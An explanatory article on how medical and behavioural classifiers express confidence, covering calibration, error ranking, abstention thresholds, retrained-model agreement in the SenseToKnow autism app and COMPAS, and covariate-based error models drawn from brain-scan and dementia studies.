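# How health and behaviour classifiers report their own certainty: confidence scores, calibration and abstention

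## What it means for a classifier to report its certainty

In health care and psychology, a classifier is a statistical model that uses recorded facts about a person, such as questionnaire answers, laboratory values or a brain scan, to output a category like "ill" or "not ill". Most classifiers compute a number before assigning the category. Developers can turn that number into a confidence score, which estimates how likely an individual prediction is to be correct. They can also program the software to abstain, meaning that it gives no label, when the score is too low. Clinical products often report an abstention as "indeterminate" or "inconclusive".

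### Average accuracy and the single patient

Suppose a classifier labels a 58-year-old woman with chest pain "not ill". Its developers tested it on 1,000 people, and it was right for 900 of them. That 90% accuracy describes the whole test group and may not apply to her. For example, the classifier might have been right for 760 of the 800 people with textbook symptoms (95%) but only 140 of the 200 with unusual symptoms (70%). A doctor who quotes 90% to her would then understate the accuracy for patients like her by 5 percentage points if her symptoms are textbook, or overstate it by 20 if they are unusual.

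Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who cares about the reliability of her own test result, for which average reliability is a poor substitute. But her prediction is either right or wrong, so any percentage attached to it describes a group of people like her, and methods differ in how narrowly they define that group. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, liken the difference between a broad group and a narrow one to the difference between the average five-year survival for a cancer and the survival predicted from one patient's clinical features. They add that, in general, no method can guarantee reliability for every individual without making assumptions about the data.

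### Predicted risk and confidence in the label

A classifier usually bases its label on a predicted risk, which is the model's probability that the person has the condition. A predicted risk of 5% is low, but it gives high confidence in the label "not ill", because that label has a 95% chance of being correct if the 5% is right. A predicted risk of 95% gives equal confidence in the label "ill". At 50%, both labels are equally likely to be correct. The confidence score is therefore usually the largest class probability. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) call this the softmax response in their survey of the field, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*.

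Using the largest class probability as the confidence score can mislead in medicine, because it assumes that the software always gives the more probable label. Clinics often use a different rule. If a screening programme flags everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, a man with a predicted risk of 20% gets the label "ill". His largest class probability is 80%, but that is the predicted probability that he is not ill. The predicted probability that his label is correct is only 20%.

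### Calibration, error ranking, coverage and selective risk

Write x for the recorded facts about a person, y for the true outcome, f(x) for the label and c(x) for the confidence score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a confidence score it means that, for every value s that the score takes,

P( f(x) = y, given c(x) = s ) = s

so that of predictions given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Predicted risk has its own version: of the people with a predicted risk of 5%, 5% turn out to be ill. (Statisticians have several measures of how far a model falls short of this.)

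Error ranking is how well a confidence score places correct predictions above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical values. One way to put a number on it is to draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and compare their scores:

error ranking = P( c(correct) > c(incorrect) ) + ½ × P( c(correct) = c(incorrect) )

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In selective prediction, the software gives a label only when the confidence score passes a threshold t, and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases for which it gives a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

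coverage = P( c(x) > t )

selective risk = P( f(x) ≠ y, given c(x) > t )

Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Its effect on selective risk depends on how the confidence scores rank errors relative to correct predictions, which calibration alone does not determine.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for deciding which predictions to distrust. Suppose a model outputs "not ill, 90% confidence" for each of 100 people, and 10 of them are ill. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 90 of its 100 predictions at 90% confidence are correct. But every correct prediction has the same confidence as every incorrect one, so the error ranking is 0.5. A threshold below 90% accepts all 100 predictions, with a selective risk of 10%, and a threshold above 90% accepts none. A developer could get this result without any information about individual patients, by predicting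 "not ill" for everyone and using the share of healthy people in the group as the confidence.

The table compares that model (A) with two other invented ones. All three label the same 100 people "not ill" and make the same 10 errors.

| Model | Confidence scores | Calibrated? | Error ranking | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all 100 people (10 errors) | Yes | 0.50 | All 100 at 10% risk, or nobody |
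| B | 98% for 50 people (1 error), 82% for 50 (9 errors) | Yes | 0.72 | 50 people at 2% risk |
| C | 99.9% for the first 50 (1 error), 99% for the others (9 errors) | No | 0.72 | 50 people at 2% risk |

Model C's scores are badly inflated, but they rank the predictions exactly as well as B's, and a threshold between 99% and 99.9% gives the same 50 answers with the same single error. The inflation does harm when someone takes a score literally. For example, a doctor might tell one of the second 50 people that their result is 99% certain, when only 82% of the results in that group are correct.

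### Noisy outcomes and too few similar cases

Suppose a hospital has records of 10 earlier patients who closely resemble the woman with chest pain, and 3 of them turned out to be ill. Her predicted risk is 30%. It would also be 30% if the hospital had 1,000 such records and 300 of those patients were ill. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n cases is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 14 percentage points for the 10 records and 1.4 for the 1,000. More records reduce that error, but they don't change the proportion of people with her recorded facts who are ill. Even with a million records, the label "not ill" would be wrong for 30% of people like her.

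Aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt that remains because people with identical records have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from lack of knowledge, here from having too few similar cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that someone may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, where a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of an estimate of 20% because there is too little data.

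Kompa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two patients. They drew 1,000 resampled versions of a public heart disease dataset, fitted a logistic regression (a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) to each, and recorded the risk each model gave the two patients. The first patient's mean risk was 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and the second's was 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3. They would trust the first prediction more and seek further information on the second patient. That is sensible if the doctor wants the risk itself, but less obviously right if the doctor wants a label, because even a perfectly steady risk of 55% leaves the label "ill" wrong 45% of the time. The first patient's mean risk is also fewer standard deviations from 50% than the second's, so if the spreads are roughly symmetrical, the first patient's label is more likely to flip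 from one resampled model to the next.

The rule that more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty holds only when "more data" means more people with the same facts recorded. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a new measurement can separate groups that used to overlap, so a blood test may remove doubt that would remain however many patients were added.

Some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink with more of the same data either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small constructed example. All the training cases come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips, and the model must predict an outcome in another region, where an unknown fact fixes it. No number of cases from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it. A model built only from adults' records may have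 much the same problem with a child. Some children's records would reduce its uncertainty, even if another ten thousand adults' records would not.

The two sources of uncertainty give a classifier different reasons to abstain. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which withholds labels for cases near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which withholds them for cases unlike the training data. In their health-care example of novelty rejection, a system avoids making predictions for patients younger than those used to build the model. A high class probability does not rule out novelty, because a case can be far from the boundary and also unlike any patient in the training data.

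### Predictive value and prevalence

Medicine had terms for the reliability of a test long before machine learning. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test labels "ill", and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it labels "not ill". Both describe how the test labels people whose true condition is known, but a patient who has only a test result needs to know how likely that result is to be correct. Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled "ill" who are ill, and negative predictive value is the share of people labelled "not ill" who are healthy.

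Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition. Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it on 1,000 people at a specialist clinic where 30% are ill. It labels 270 of the 300 ill people correctly and wrongly labels 70 of the 700 healthy people "ill". The positive predictive value is 270 out of 340, or 79%. Now use it to screen 1,000 people of whom 2% are ill. It finds 18 of the 20 ill people and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, about 16%. The negative predictive value moves the other way, from 95% to 99.8%. In general,

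positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is generous, since people found by screening often have milder illness that is harder to detect.

A calibrated confidence score on the label "ill" is in effect a positive predictive value for people with that score, so it also depends on how common the illness is. A score of 79% that was accurate at the clinic would be far too high in the screening programme, even though the model had not changed. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built on and those it is now used on. Kompa and colleagues use the narrower term label shift for a change in how common each outcome is when ill people and healthy people each look the same as before.

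### Where the reject option came from

Abstention began with machines for reading bank cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink, designed a recogniser with one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. Chow's paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), treats reading as a statistical decision in which a misread character is normally worse than a rejected one. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave Chow's rule its simplest form, which is to reject a case when its highest class probability falls below 1 − t, where t reflects how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Chow also proved that each further rejection avoids about t errors, so at t = 0.2, five further rejections avoid about one error and lose four correct readings. Both the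 rule and this result assume that the class probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a clinical model's always do to some extent.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage when the probabilities are unknown. They asked whether a classifier could avoid all errors by abstaining enough. Their strategy keeps every candidate model that fits the training data perfectly and labels a new case only where all of them agree. If one candidate is exactly right, the selective risk is zero. However, for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, they found a distribution of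 cases on which any error-free strategy must reject everything. They also assumed noise-free outcomes, which are rare in medicine.

### The medical argument for "I don't know"

In 2021, Kompa and colleagues argued that medical software should be able to abstain by returning "I don't know", prompting doctors to consult a colleague as they already do with unusual cases. Most medical software could not do this at the time, including four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016.

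On a ward where patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors could first attend to patients for whom a model raises a confident alarm, then examine those with uncertain alarms and order more laboratory tests for them. A model that locates organs in scans should report high uncertainty for a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. Rising uncertainty could also warn a hospital that its patients differ from those in the training data. When a model abstains, the software can still display its output while flagging the case for a human. Over time, doctors would probably come to trust a model whose uncertainty proved well calibrated.

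Using a confidence score to decide when to seek a second opinion assumes that the score drops when the model is about to fail. But the cases where a second opinion matters most, such as patients with mirrored organs, are those for which training data offer the least guidance. In 2019 Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrated confident failure with two mistakes by EfficientNet, a neural network for recognising images. It had labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%, so a threshold of 80% would have accepted both wrong labels.

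## Getting a confidence score from the model itself

The confidence scores that are easiest to obtain require only the model. Some use the class probabilities that a single model computes for a person. Others come from training the same kind of model many times on slightly different samples of cases and counting how often the resulting models give that person the same label.

### Scores from one set of probabilities

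Sort a person's class probabilities from largest to smallest and call them p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The highest class probability is p₁, and the margin is the gap between the top two, p₁ − p₂. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over all the classes:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it peaks at 1 bit when both are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so a developer who uses it as a confidence score has to reverse its sign.

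For the woman with chest pain, whose predicted risk was 30%, the highest class probability is 0.70, the margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and the entropy is 0.88 bits.

With two classes, these numbers carry the same information. Since p₂ = 1 − p₁, the margin equals 2p₁ − 1, which rises with p₁. Entropy falls as p₁ goes from 0.5 to 1, because its slope there, log₂((1 − p₁)/p₁), is negative. All three scores therefore rank any group of patients in the same order of confidence. A threshold on one score also has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, accepting cases with p₁ above 0.8 is the same as accepting those with a margin above 0.6 or an entropy below 0.72 bits.

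With three or more classes, the top class probability (p₁), the margin and the entropy can rank predictions differently. Suppose a model gives one child probabilities of 0.50 for autism, 0.49 for developmental delay and 0.01 for neither, and gives another 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The first child's label has the higher class probability and the lower entropy, but the second child's has the larger margin. If the probabilities are right and the aim is a correct label, p₁ is the score to use, because it is the probability that the label is correct. The first child's small margin is still useful, because it suggests that a test for telling autism from developmental delay would help.

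Rasool and Washington (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, used a model's own probabilities to decide which of its outputs to replace. The model sorted facial expressions in home videos of 50 autistic and 50 neurotypical children into seven emotions. Trained crowd workers labelled the frames where its probability fell below a threshold or it gave no answer, and a classifier then used the labels to predict autism. At a threshold of 0.9, the workers labelled 597 of the 1,000 frames. Mean sensitivity was 0.66, compared with 0.51 at a threshold of 0.1, though performance did not improve steadily in between. Human labels might have helped just as much on randomly chosen frames, so the gain doesn't show that the probabilities picked out the right ones.

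### Agreement among retrained models

A model's probabilities depend partly on which patients happened to be in the training data. A single set of probabilities does not show how much, but a developer can find out by retraining the model on resampled versions of the data, as Kompa and colleagues did for heart disease.

Suppose 10 models trained this way label the woman with chest pain, 9 of them "not ill" and 1 "ill". The majority share is 0.9. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, prefer a measure they call self-consistency, the chance that two of the models picked at random give the same label. If B₀ models choose one label and B₁ the other,

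self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Her self-consistency is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. The lowest possible value is about 0.5, because roughly half of all pairs of models agree even when the models split evenly. With two classes, majority share and self-consistency rank people in the same order.

Neither has to match the ranking by class probability. If every retrained model puts a man's risk at 40%, they all label him "not ill", although his highest class probability is only 0.60. If the models put another man's risk anywhere from 10% to 60%, averaging 30%, his highest class probability is higher, at 0.70, but the models disagree on his label.

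### The SenseToKnow autism app

Duke University's SenseToKnow app is a well-documented clinical use of agreement. Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, tested it on 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months during routine visits to four clinics. Each child sat on a parent's lap and watched short films on an iPad while the camera recorded their face. An examiner called the child's name three times, and the child then played a bubble-popping game. The session took about 10 minutes. Software turned the recording into 23 behavioural measures, such as how long the child looked at people rather than objects and how quickly they turned when called. Later assessments and health records showed that 49 of the children were autistic and another 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism. The researchers counted the other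 328 as neurotypical.

They then trained 1,000 models with XGBoost, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They reshuffled the children for each model, so that the training set changed each time, and kept the children used for evaluation separate from those used for training. Each model gave each child a yes-or-no label. They call the share of the 1,000 models that labelled a child "autism" the prediction confidence score.

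Confidence is high when that number is near 0 or 1 and low in between, so it is not a confidence score in the usual sense. A child with a score of 0.02, for example, has a very consistent "neurotypical" label. Perochon and colleagues called a result "conclusive" if at least 80% of the models agreed on either label, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They chose the share of votes needed for the final label "autism" by maximising sensitivity plus specificity, so that share need not be one half.

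The table shows the results as the level of agreement required increased. It covers the 377 autistic and neurotypical children and leaves out those with other delays. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from the published counts.

| Agreement required | Children labelled (coverage) | Wrong labels (selective risk) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value in the sample | Same, at about 2% prevalence |
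|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 377 (100%) | 69 (18.3%) | 87.8% | 80.8% | 40.6% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 311 (82%) | 37 (11.9%) | 87.8% | 88.1% | 52.9% | 13.6% |
| 85% | 297 (79%) | 34 (11.4%) | 89.7% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 14.1% |
| 90% | 279 (74%) | 28 (10.0%) | 88.9% | 90.1% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| 95% | 251 (67%) | 18 (7.2%) | 91.4% | 93.1% | 68.1% | 21.9% |

Agreement did identify the doubtful cases. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 66 children with inconclusive results. The app labelled 34 of them correctly and 32 incorrectly, which is about chance. If children in the same band of agreement count as ties, the error ranking across the whole table is about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

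Of those 32 wrong labels, 31 were false alarms, so abstaining on the inconclusive cases would spare many families a needless referral. It would also reduce the number of autistic children the app correctly flags from 43 of 49 to 36. Sensitivity stays at 87.8% in the second row only because the calculation excludes inconclusive cases.

The share of models that vote "autism" is a poor guide to the probability that a child is autistic. At the strictest cut-off, at least 95% of the models agreed on "autism" for 47 children, of whom 32 (68%) were autistic. When at least 95% agreed on "neurotypical", they were right for 201 of 204 children. The "autism" labels were less reliable partly because autism was much rarer in the sample. The researchers also gave autistic children extra weight in training to make up for their small number, which pushes votes towards "autism". In the general population,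 where about 2% of children are autistic, only 22% of "autism" labels with at least 95% agreement would be right. Developers need to correct the vote share using held-out data before anyone reads it as a probability.

Even the 22% may be too high, because it excludes children with other delays, whom a clinic would also screen. When Perochon and colleagues counted these children as non-autistic and labelled every child, the positive predictive value fell from 40.6% to 32.5% in the sample and from 8.8% to 8.2% at population prevalence.

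### Results for Black children

Sensitivity was similar across racial groups, but specificity was lower for Black children than for white children. The app correctly labelled 211 of 255 neurotypical white children (82.7%) but only 15 of 28 neurotypical Black children (53.6%). With only 28 children, the second figure has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The gap between the two groups is still about three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

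Some of the 13 false alarms might have been correct. Children whose parents and doctors raised no concerns, and whose questionnaires were negative, did not get a full diagnostic assessment. Perochon and colleagues cite evidence that the standard parent questionnaire is less accurate for children of colour, so a few autistic Black children may have been counted as neurotypical. This is speculation, and many of the 13 would have to have been counted wrongly to close the gap. The published results do not split the confidence bands by race, so they don't show whether an "inconclusive" rule would have caught these errors or whether the models agreed on them.

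### A separate score for recording quality

A child who wriggles off the parent's lap halfway through leaves an incomplete recording. The app therefore computes a quality score alongside the vote share:

quality = sum over all measures of (importance of the measure × completeness of its data)

The importances add up to 1. Completeness is the share of planned observations that the app obtained, so if only two of the three name calls were usable, the name-response measures have a completeness of 2/3. For the bubble game, completeness rises with the number of touches and reaches 1 at 15 touches. The median quality score was 93.9%.

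The US National Institute of Mental Health, in *Digital autism screening tool could enhance early identification*, advises that a low score for quality may mean repeating the session, while high prediction confidence makes the result more credible. In Duke University's *Tablet-based AI App Measures Multiple Behavioral Indicators to Screen for Autism*, Matias Di Martino, one of the developers, compared such information to knowing whether a blood sample was big enough for a reliable test. The comparison fits the quality score better than the confidence score, because a complete recording can still show a child with a mixture of autistic and neurotypical behaviour.

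Only 28 of the 377 children had quality scores below 75%, but the app did badly on them. It flagged 22 as autistic, and 12 of those were neurotypical. One likely cause is that Perochon and colleagues coded missing measures in a way that let the models use their absence as a clue. That is reasonable if autistic toddlers are more likely to have missing data, and there is some sign in this study that they are. The researchers report no difference in quality between diagnostic groups, yet 10 of the 49 autistic children fell below 75%, compared with 18 of the 328 neurotypical ones. But the coding also means the models can classify a neurotypical toddler who is merely tired or bored as autistic.

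### Later studies of the app

In *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*, Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues (2024) had parents run the app at home on their own phones or tablets. Among 620 toddlers, 188 of them autistic, sensitivity was 83.0% and specificity 93.3%. The positive predictive value was 84.3%, compared with 8.8% in the clinic study, but much of the difference is due to the high proportion of autistic children in the home sample (30%). At 2% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 20%, still more than double the clinic figure. Musich, in an online article with the same title, writes that the home version performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups, but he doesn't give the specificity for Black children, which would settle whether it did.

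The team has since studied older children. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Autism Digital Phenotyping in Preschool- and School-Age Children*, found differences between autistic and neurotypical children aged 3 to 8 on several of the app's measures. In a commentary, Catherine Lord and a colleague had raised the harder question of whether the app detects autism in particular or neurodevelopmental differences in general. To test this, Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, compared 183 children with autism, ADHD, both or neither. After correction for multiple comparisons, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 measures and ADHD with none. This is good evidence about groups, but the study was not designed to classify individual children.

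All 1,000 models vote on a single recording, so their agreement can't show whether the child would get the same label after another session. In the 2026 study, 94 children repeated the session, typically a week later, and the researchers computed an intraclass correlation for each measure. This is 1 if children's results are the same both times and near 0 if the differences between children don't persist. It was 0.78 for the complexity of head movements during social films, but 0.43 for the share of time spent looking at people and 0.28 for the delay in responding to a name. The last two were among the three most influential measures in the toddler model, though toddlers may differ from older children in how repeatable their results are.

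### Agreement in predicting reoffending

Courts and researchers have used statistical models to predict whether people will reoffend. Cooper and colleagues tested how much such predictions depend on which examples happen to be in the training data by training 100 logistic regression models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, so a court using just one of the models would in effect have labelled that second person at random.

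Such cases were common. With 101 random forests, each combining many decision trees, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to the minimum of 0.5. This was hard to see from the models' average error rates.

Cooper and colleagues then had the software abstain whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75. This requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree, a stricter rule than the autism app's 80%. With random forests, the rule would withhold a label from almost half the people. With logistic regression, it lowered the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model predicted would. Among those who still got a label, the rate fell from 14.7% to 11.4% for non-white people and from 12.6% to 8.4% for white people, so the gap between the groups grew from 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

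### Why agreement is not correctness

Retraining changes which cases a model learns from, but not the measurements, the type of model or how the outcomes were recorded. Any error from these sources therefore appears in every retrained copy. Cooper and colleagues point out that self-consistency does not use the true outcomes, and that models can agree perfectly while all being wrong.

This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data. The models that all put a man's risk at 40% agree completely on "not ill", but if that risk is right, the label has a 40% chance of being wrong. The highest class probability, 0.60, gives a much better warning. Agreement is more useful when a single model reports 0.9 based on a few similar cases and its retrained copies give widely varying probabilities.

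Models can also agree unanimously on a wrong label because they all lack the same information. SenseToKnow does not measure restricted and repetitive behaviours, which are part of the diagnosis of autism. An autistic child who watches the films attentively and turns promptly when called may look neurotypical on all 23 measures, and training more models on those measures would only add votes for the wrong label. At the strictest cut-off, the app confidently labelled 3 autistic children "neurotypical" and 15 neurotypical children "autism". The models consistently misclassify some people in this way, and a threshold on agreement won't catch them.

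Agreement also depends on how the developer produces the copies. Models trained on reshuffled versions of one group of toddlers share most of their training cases, so they tend to agree more than models trained on entirely new groups. Averaging also increases agreement. In one version of their method, Cooper and colleagues combined models into ensembles that decide by majority vote, then measured agreement among the ensembles. On a dataset about people's incomes, the software abstained less often as a result, but it was wrong about 14% of the people it labelled, compared with 8% when they measured agreement among the original models.

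## Using age and other facts about the person to predict errors

When retrained models all misclassify the same person, counting their votes won't reveal the error. But if the people they misclassify are alike in some recorded way, such as age or years of education, a developer can train a second model to predict the errors. This model uses covariates (recorded facts about the person or the measurement) to estimate the probability that the classifier's label is correct. That probability can serve as the confidence score.

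### Building an error model

The developer first collects the classifier's predictions for people whose data were not used to train it. Predictions for the training cases are unsuitable because a flexible classifier may get nearly all of them right, leaving almost no errors to learn from. If there are too few people to set some aside, the developer can use cross-validation, which involves training the classifier on nine tenths of the people, predicting labels for the remaining tenth, and repeating this with a different tenth each time until everyone has a prediction.

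Next, the developer marks each prediction 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and fits a logistic regression to the marks. With age as the only covariate, the formula could be

log( P(correct) / P(wrong) ) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × label + b₃ × (age × label)

where "label" is the classifier's predicted label, coded as a number. The b₃ term is an interaction. It allows age to raise confidence in one label and lower it in the other, which b₁ and b₂ can't do on their own. Other covariates enter in the same way, each with its own interaction with the label. It usually makes sense to add the classifier's class probability too, since otherwise the error model ignores whether the case was borderline.

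The developer then tests the error model on people whose data trained neither model, and compares how well it ranks likely errors with how well the class probability alone ranks them. Separate test data are needed because error models easily fit chance patterns. If a classifier gets 30% of 129 people wrong, the error model has only about 39 errors to learn from, or roughly 10 for each combination of two age groups and two labels.

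### The same people misclassified again and again

The best-known evidence that a classifier's errors vary with covariates comes from brain scans. Greene, Shen and colleagues scanned 129 people at Yale University while they rested, did tasks or watched films (*Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, 2022). The participants also took tests that gave 16 measures of memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities. For every pair of 268 brain regions, the researchers used the scans to compute functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of the two regions rises and falls together.

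They then trained classifiers to label each person a high or low scorer on each measure, leaving out people with scores near the norm. To label one person, they drew equal numbers of high and low scorers from everyone else, found the connections that correlated with the score, summed these into two totals, and trained a simple linear classifier on the totals. They repeated this 100 times for each person with different training samples.

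With the best type of scan for each measure, the classifiers beat chance on 14 of the 16, and mean accuracy ranged from 51% to 88%. Across all measures and types of scan, they misclassified between 12% and 59% of people.

For most measures, the classifiers labelled most people correctly in nearly every round and a smaller group wrongly in nearly every round. If the errors had depended mainly on who was in the training sample, most people would have been labelled correctly in some rounds and wrongly in others. Because the wrong labels were so consistent, a confidence score based on agreement between rounds would be close to certainty for many of them.

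Some of this consistency is unsurprising, because the training samples overlapped heavily, as they did for the autism app. Greene and colleagues compared their results with those from shuffled test scores, where errors were not concentrated in particular people. But they reshuffled the scores in every round, which would push each person's error rate towards one half anyway. The different types of scan provide better evidence. For 15 of the 16 measures, people misclassified from one type of scan also tended to be misclassified from another. The pattern also held in two other datasets, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) (163 people) and one from the Human Connectome Project (664 people). Models trained on the correctly classified people in one dataset did worse than chance on the misclassified people in another.

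### The "stereotype" explanation

To find out who these people were, the researchers related error rates to 15 covariates, separately for tests on which a person had truly scored low and tests on which they had truly scored high. Five covariates were related to errors in both cases, but each in opposite directions for low and high scores. The table gives the correlations for four of them.

| Covariate | Correlation with misclassification, low scorers | Correlation with misclassification, high scorers |
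|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.38 | +0.32 |
| Years of education | +0.32 | −0.33 |
| Overall cognitive ability | +0.31 | −0.45 |
| Head motion in the scanner | −0.40 | +0.48 |

The classifiers made fewer errors on older people than younger people among low scorers, but more among high scorers. The fifth covariate was race, which the researchers recorded as white or not white. The classifiers often mistook non-white high scorers for low scorers and white low scorers for high scorers, although they had no information about race.

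Greene and colleagues say this happened because the models had learned a stereotype. In their sample, people with low scores tended to be older, have less education and move more in the scanner. Brain scans contain traces of these facts, so a model can use them to predict the score. It then does well on people who fit the profile and fails on those who don't, such as an older person with a high score. In most cases, though, the link between brain connectivity and test score remained after the researchers controlled for all the covariates, so the models were not only detecting demographics.

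The strongest later support comes from Marek (2026), *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, a much larger study of children aged 9 and 10. It related brain scans to 649 other variables and found the strongest association with the social and economic opportunities of a child's neighbourhood. When models were trained to predict IQ from the scans of 579 children from all kinds of neighbourhood, their predictions for new children had a correlation of 0.30 with the actual scores. The correlation was 0.01 when all 579 training children came from better-off neighbourhoods, even though their IQ scores had a matching distribution. Neighbourhood and IQ were barely related in that group, so there was little stereotype to learn. The IQ models that worked on new children predicted the children's neighbourhood better than their IQ.

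### A worked example with age

The opposite signs in the table make age hard to use as a simple warning of errors. In an invented group of 100 older people, 70 score low and 30 score high, and a classifier correctly labels 56 of the low scorers and 15 of the high scorers. In an invented group of 100 younger people, 70 score high and 30 score low, and the classifier correctly labels 56 of the high scorers and 15 of the low scorers.

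The classifier labels 71 of the older people "low", correctly for 56 and wrongly for 15, who are high scorers. It labels the other 29 "high", correctly for 15.

| | Labelled "low" | Labelled "high" | Either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 56 of 71 correct (79%) | 15 of 29 correct (52%) | 71% |
| Younger people | 15 of 29 correct (52%) | 56 of 71 correct (79%) | 71% |
| Everyone | 71 of 100 correct (71%) | 71 of 100 correct (71%) | 71% |

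Accuracy is 71% in each age group and 71% for each label, so neither age nor label predicts errors on its own. Together, they separate labels that are right 79% of the time from labels that are right only slightly more than half the time.

An error model without the interaction between age and label would miss this pattern. If older and "low" are coded as +1, and younger and "high" as −1, then by symmetry a regression on age and label alone gives both a coefficient of zero and assigns everyone a 71% chance of a correct label. Adding the interaction gives b₀ = 0.69 and b₃ = 0.62, leaves b₁ and b₂ at zero, and reproduces the 79% and 52%. The error ranking is then 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. If the software abstained on the 52% group, coverage would be 71% and selective risk would fall from 29% to 21%. But each 52% estimate comes from only 29 people, so its standard error is about 9 percentage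 points, and a developer would want more data before relying on it.

Tests given by doctors show similar opposing effects. Ranson, Kuźma and colleagues (2019), in *Predictors of dementia misclassification when using brief cognitive assessments*, studied a test in which people name as many animals as they can. The odds that the test missed dementia were 0.15 times as high for nursing home residents as for other people, but the odds of a false alarm were 4.85 times as high, though this second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 18.45). Murphy notes in a news item about the study that on another test, the Mini-Mental State Examination, more education went with more missed cases and fewer false alarms.

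Ranson and colleagues studied three tests in 824 older adults and fitted separate regressions for missed cases, false alarms and all errors combined. The only covariate that consistently predicted overall errors on all three tests was the absence of a report of poor memory from someone who knew the person. A developer who looked only at overall errors might have concluded that the other covariates hardly mattered.

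Effects don't always cancel out. *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia* compared people's own reports of impairment with a separate classification of probable dementia. The two disagreed 1.72 times as often at ages 75 to 84 as in the youngest group, and 2.37 times as often at 85 and over. In this case age alone is informative, at least about when two imperfect measures disagree.

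### The true score is unknown when the model makes its prediction

The correlations that Greene and colleagues report can't be used directly as a confidence score, because they apply separately to people who truly scored low and people who truly scored high. Someone using the classifier knows only the label it gave, not the person's true score.

Converting one to the other requires knowing how common low scores are at that age, just as a test's predictive value depends on prevalence. In the example, 70% of older people score low, and their "low" labels are right 79% of the time.

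Now suppose that half of the older people score low and half score high, and the classifier still misclassifies 20% of older low scorers and 50% of older high scorers. Of 100 older people, it correctly labels 40 "low" and wrongly labels 25 "low", so the "low" labels are right 62% of the time. It correctly labels 25 "high" and wrongly labels 10 "high", so the "high" labels are right 71% of the time. This reverses the advice, because older people's "high" labels are now more reliable than their "low" labels, even though the classifier misclassifies older high scorers as often as before.

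The Yale study used test scores already adjusted for age. The adjustment is meant to make low scores about equally common at every age in the general population, though it may not do so in a particular sample. The published correlations alone therefore don't show whether to distrust a "high" label for an older person. To find out, a developer would have to refit the error model using the predicted label.

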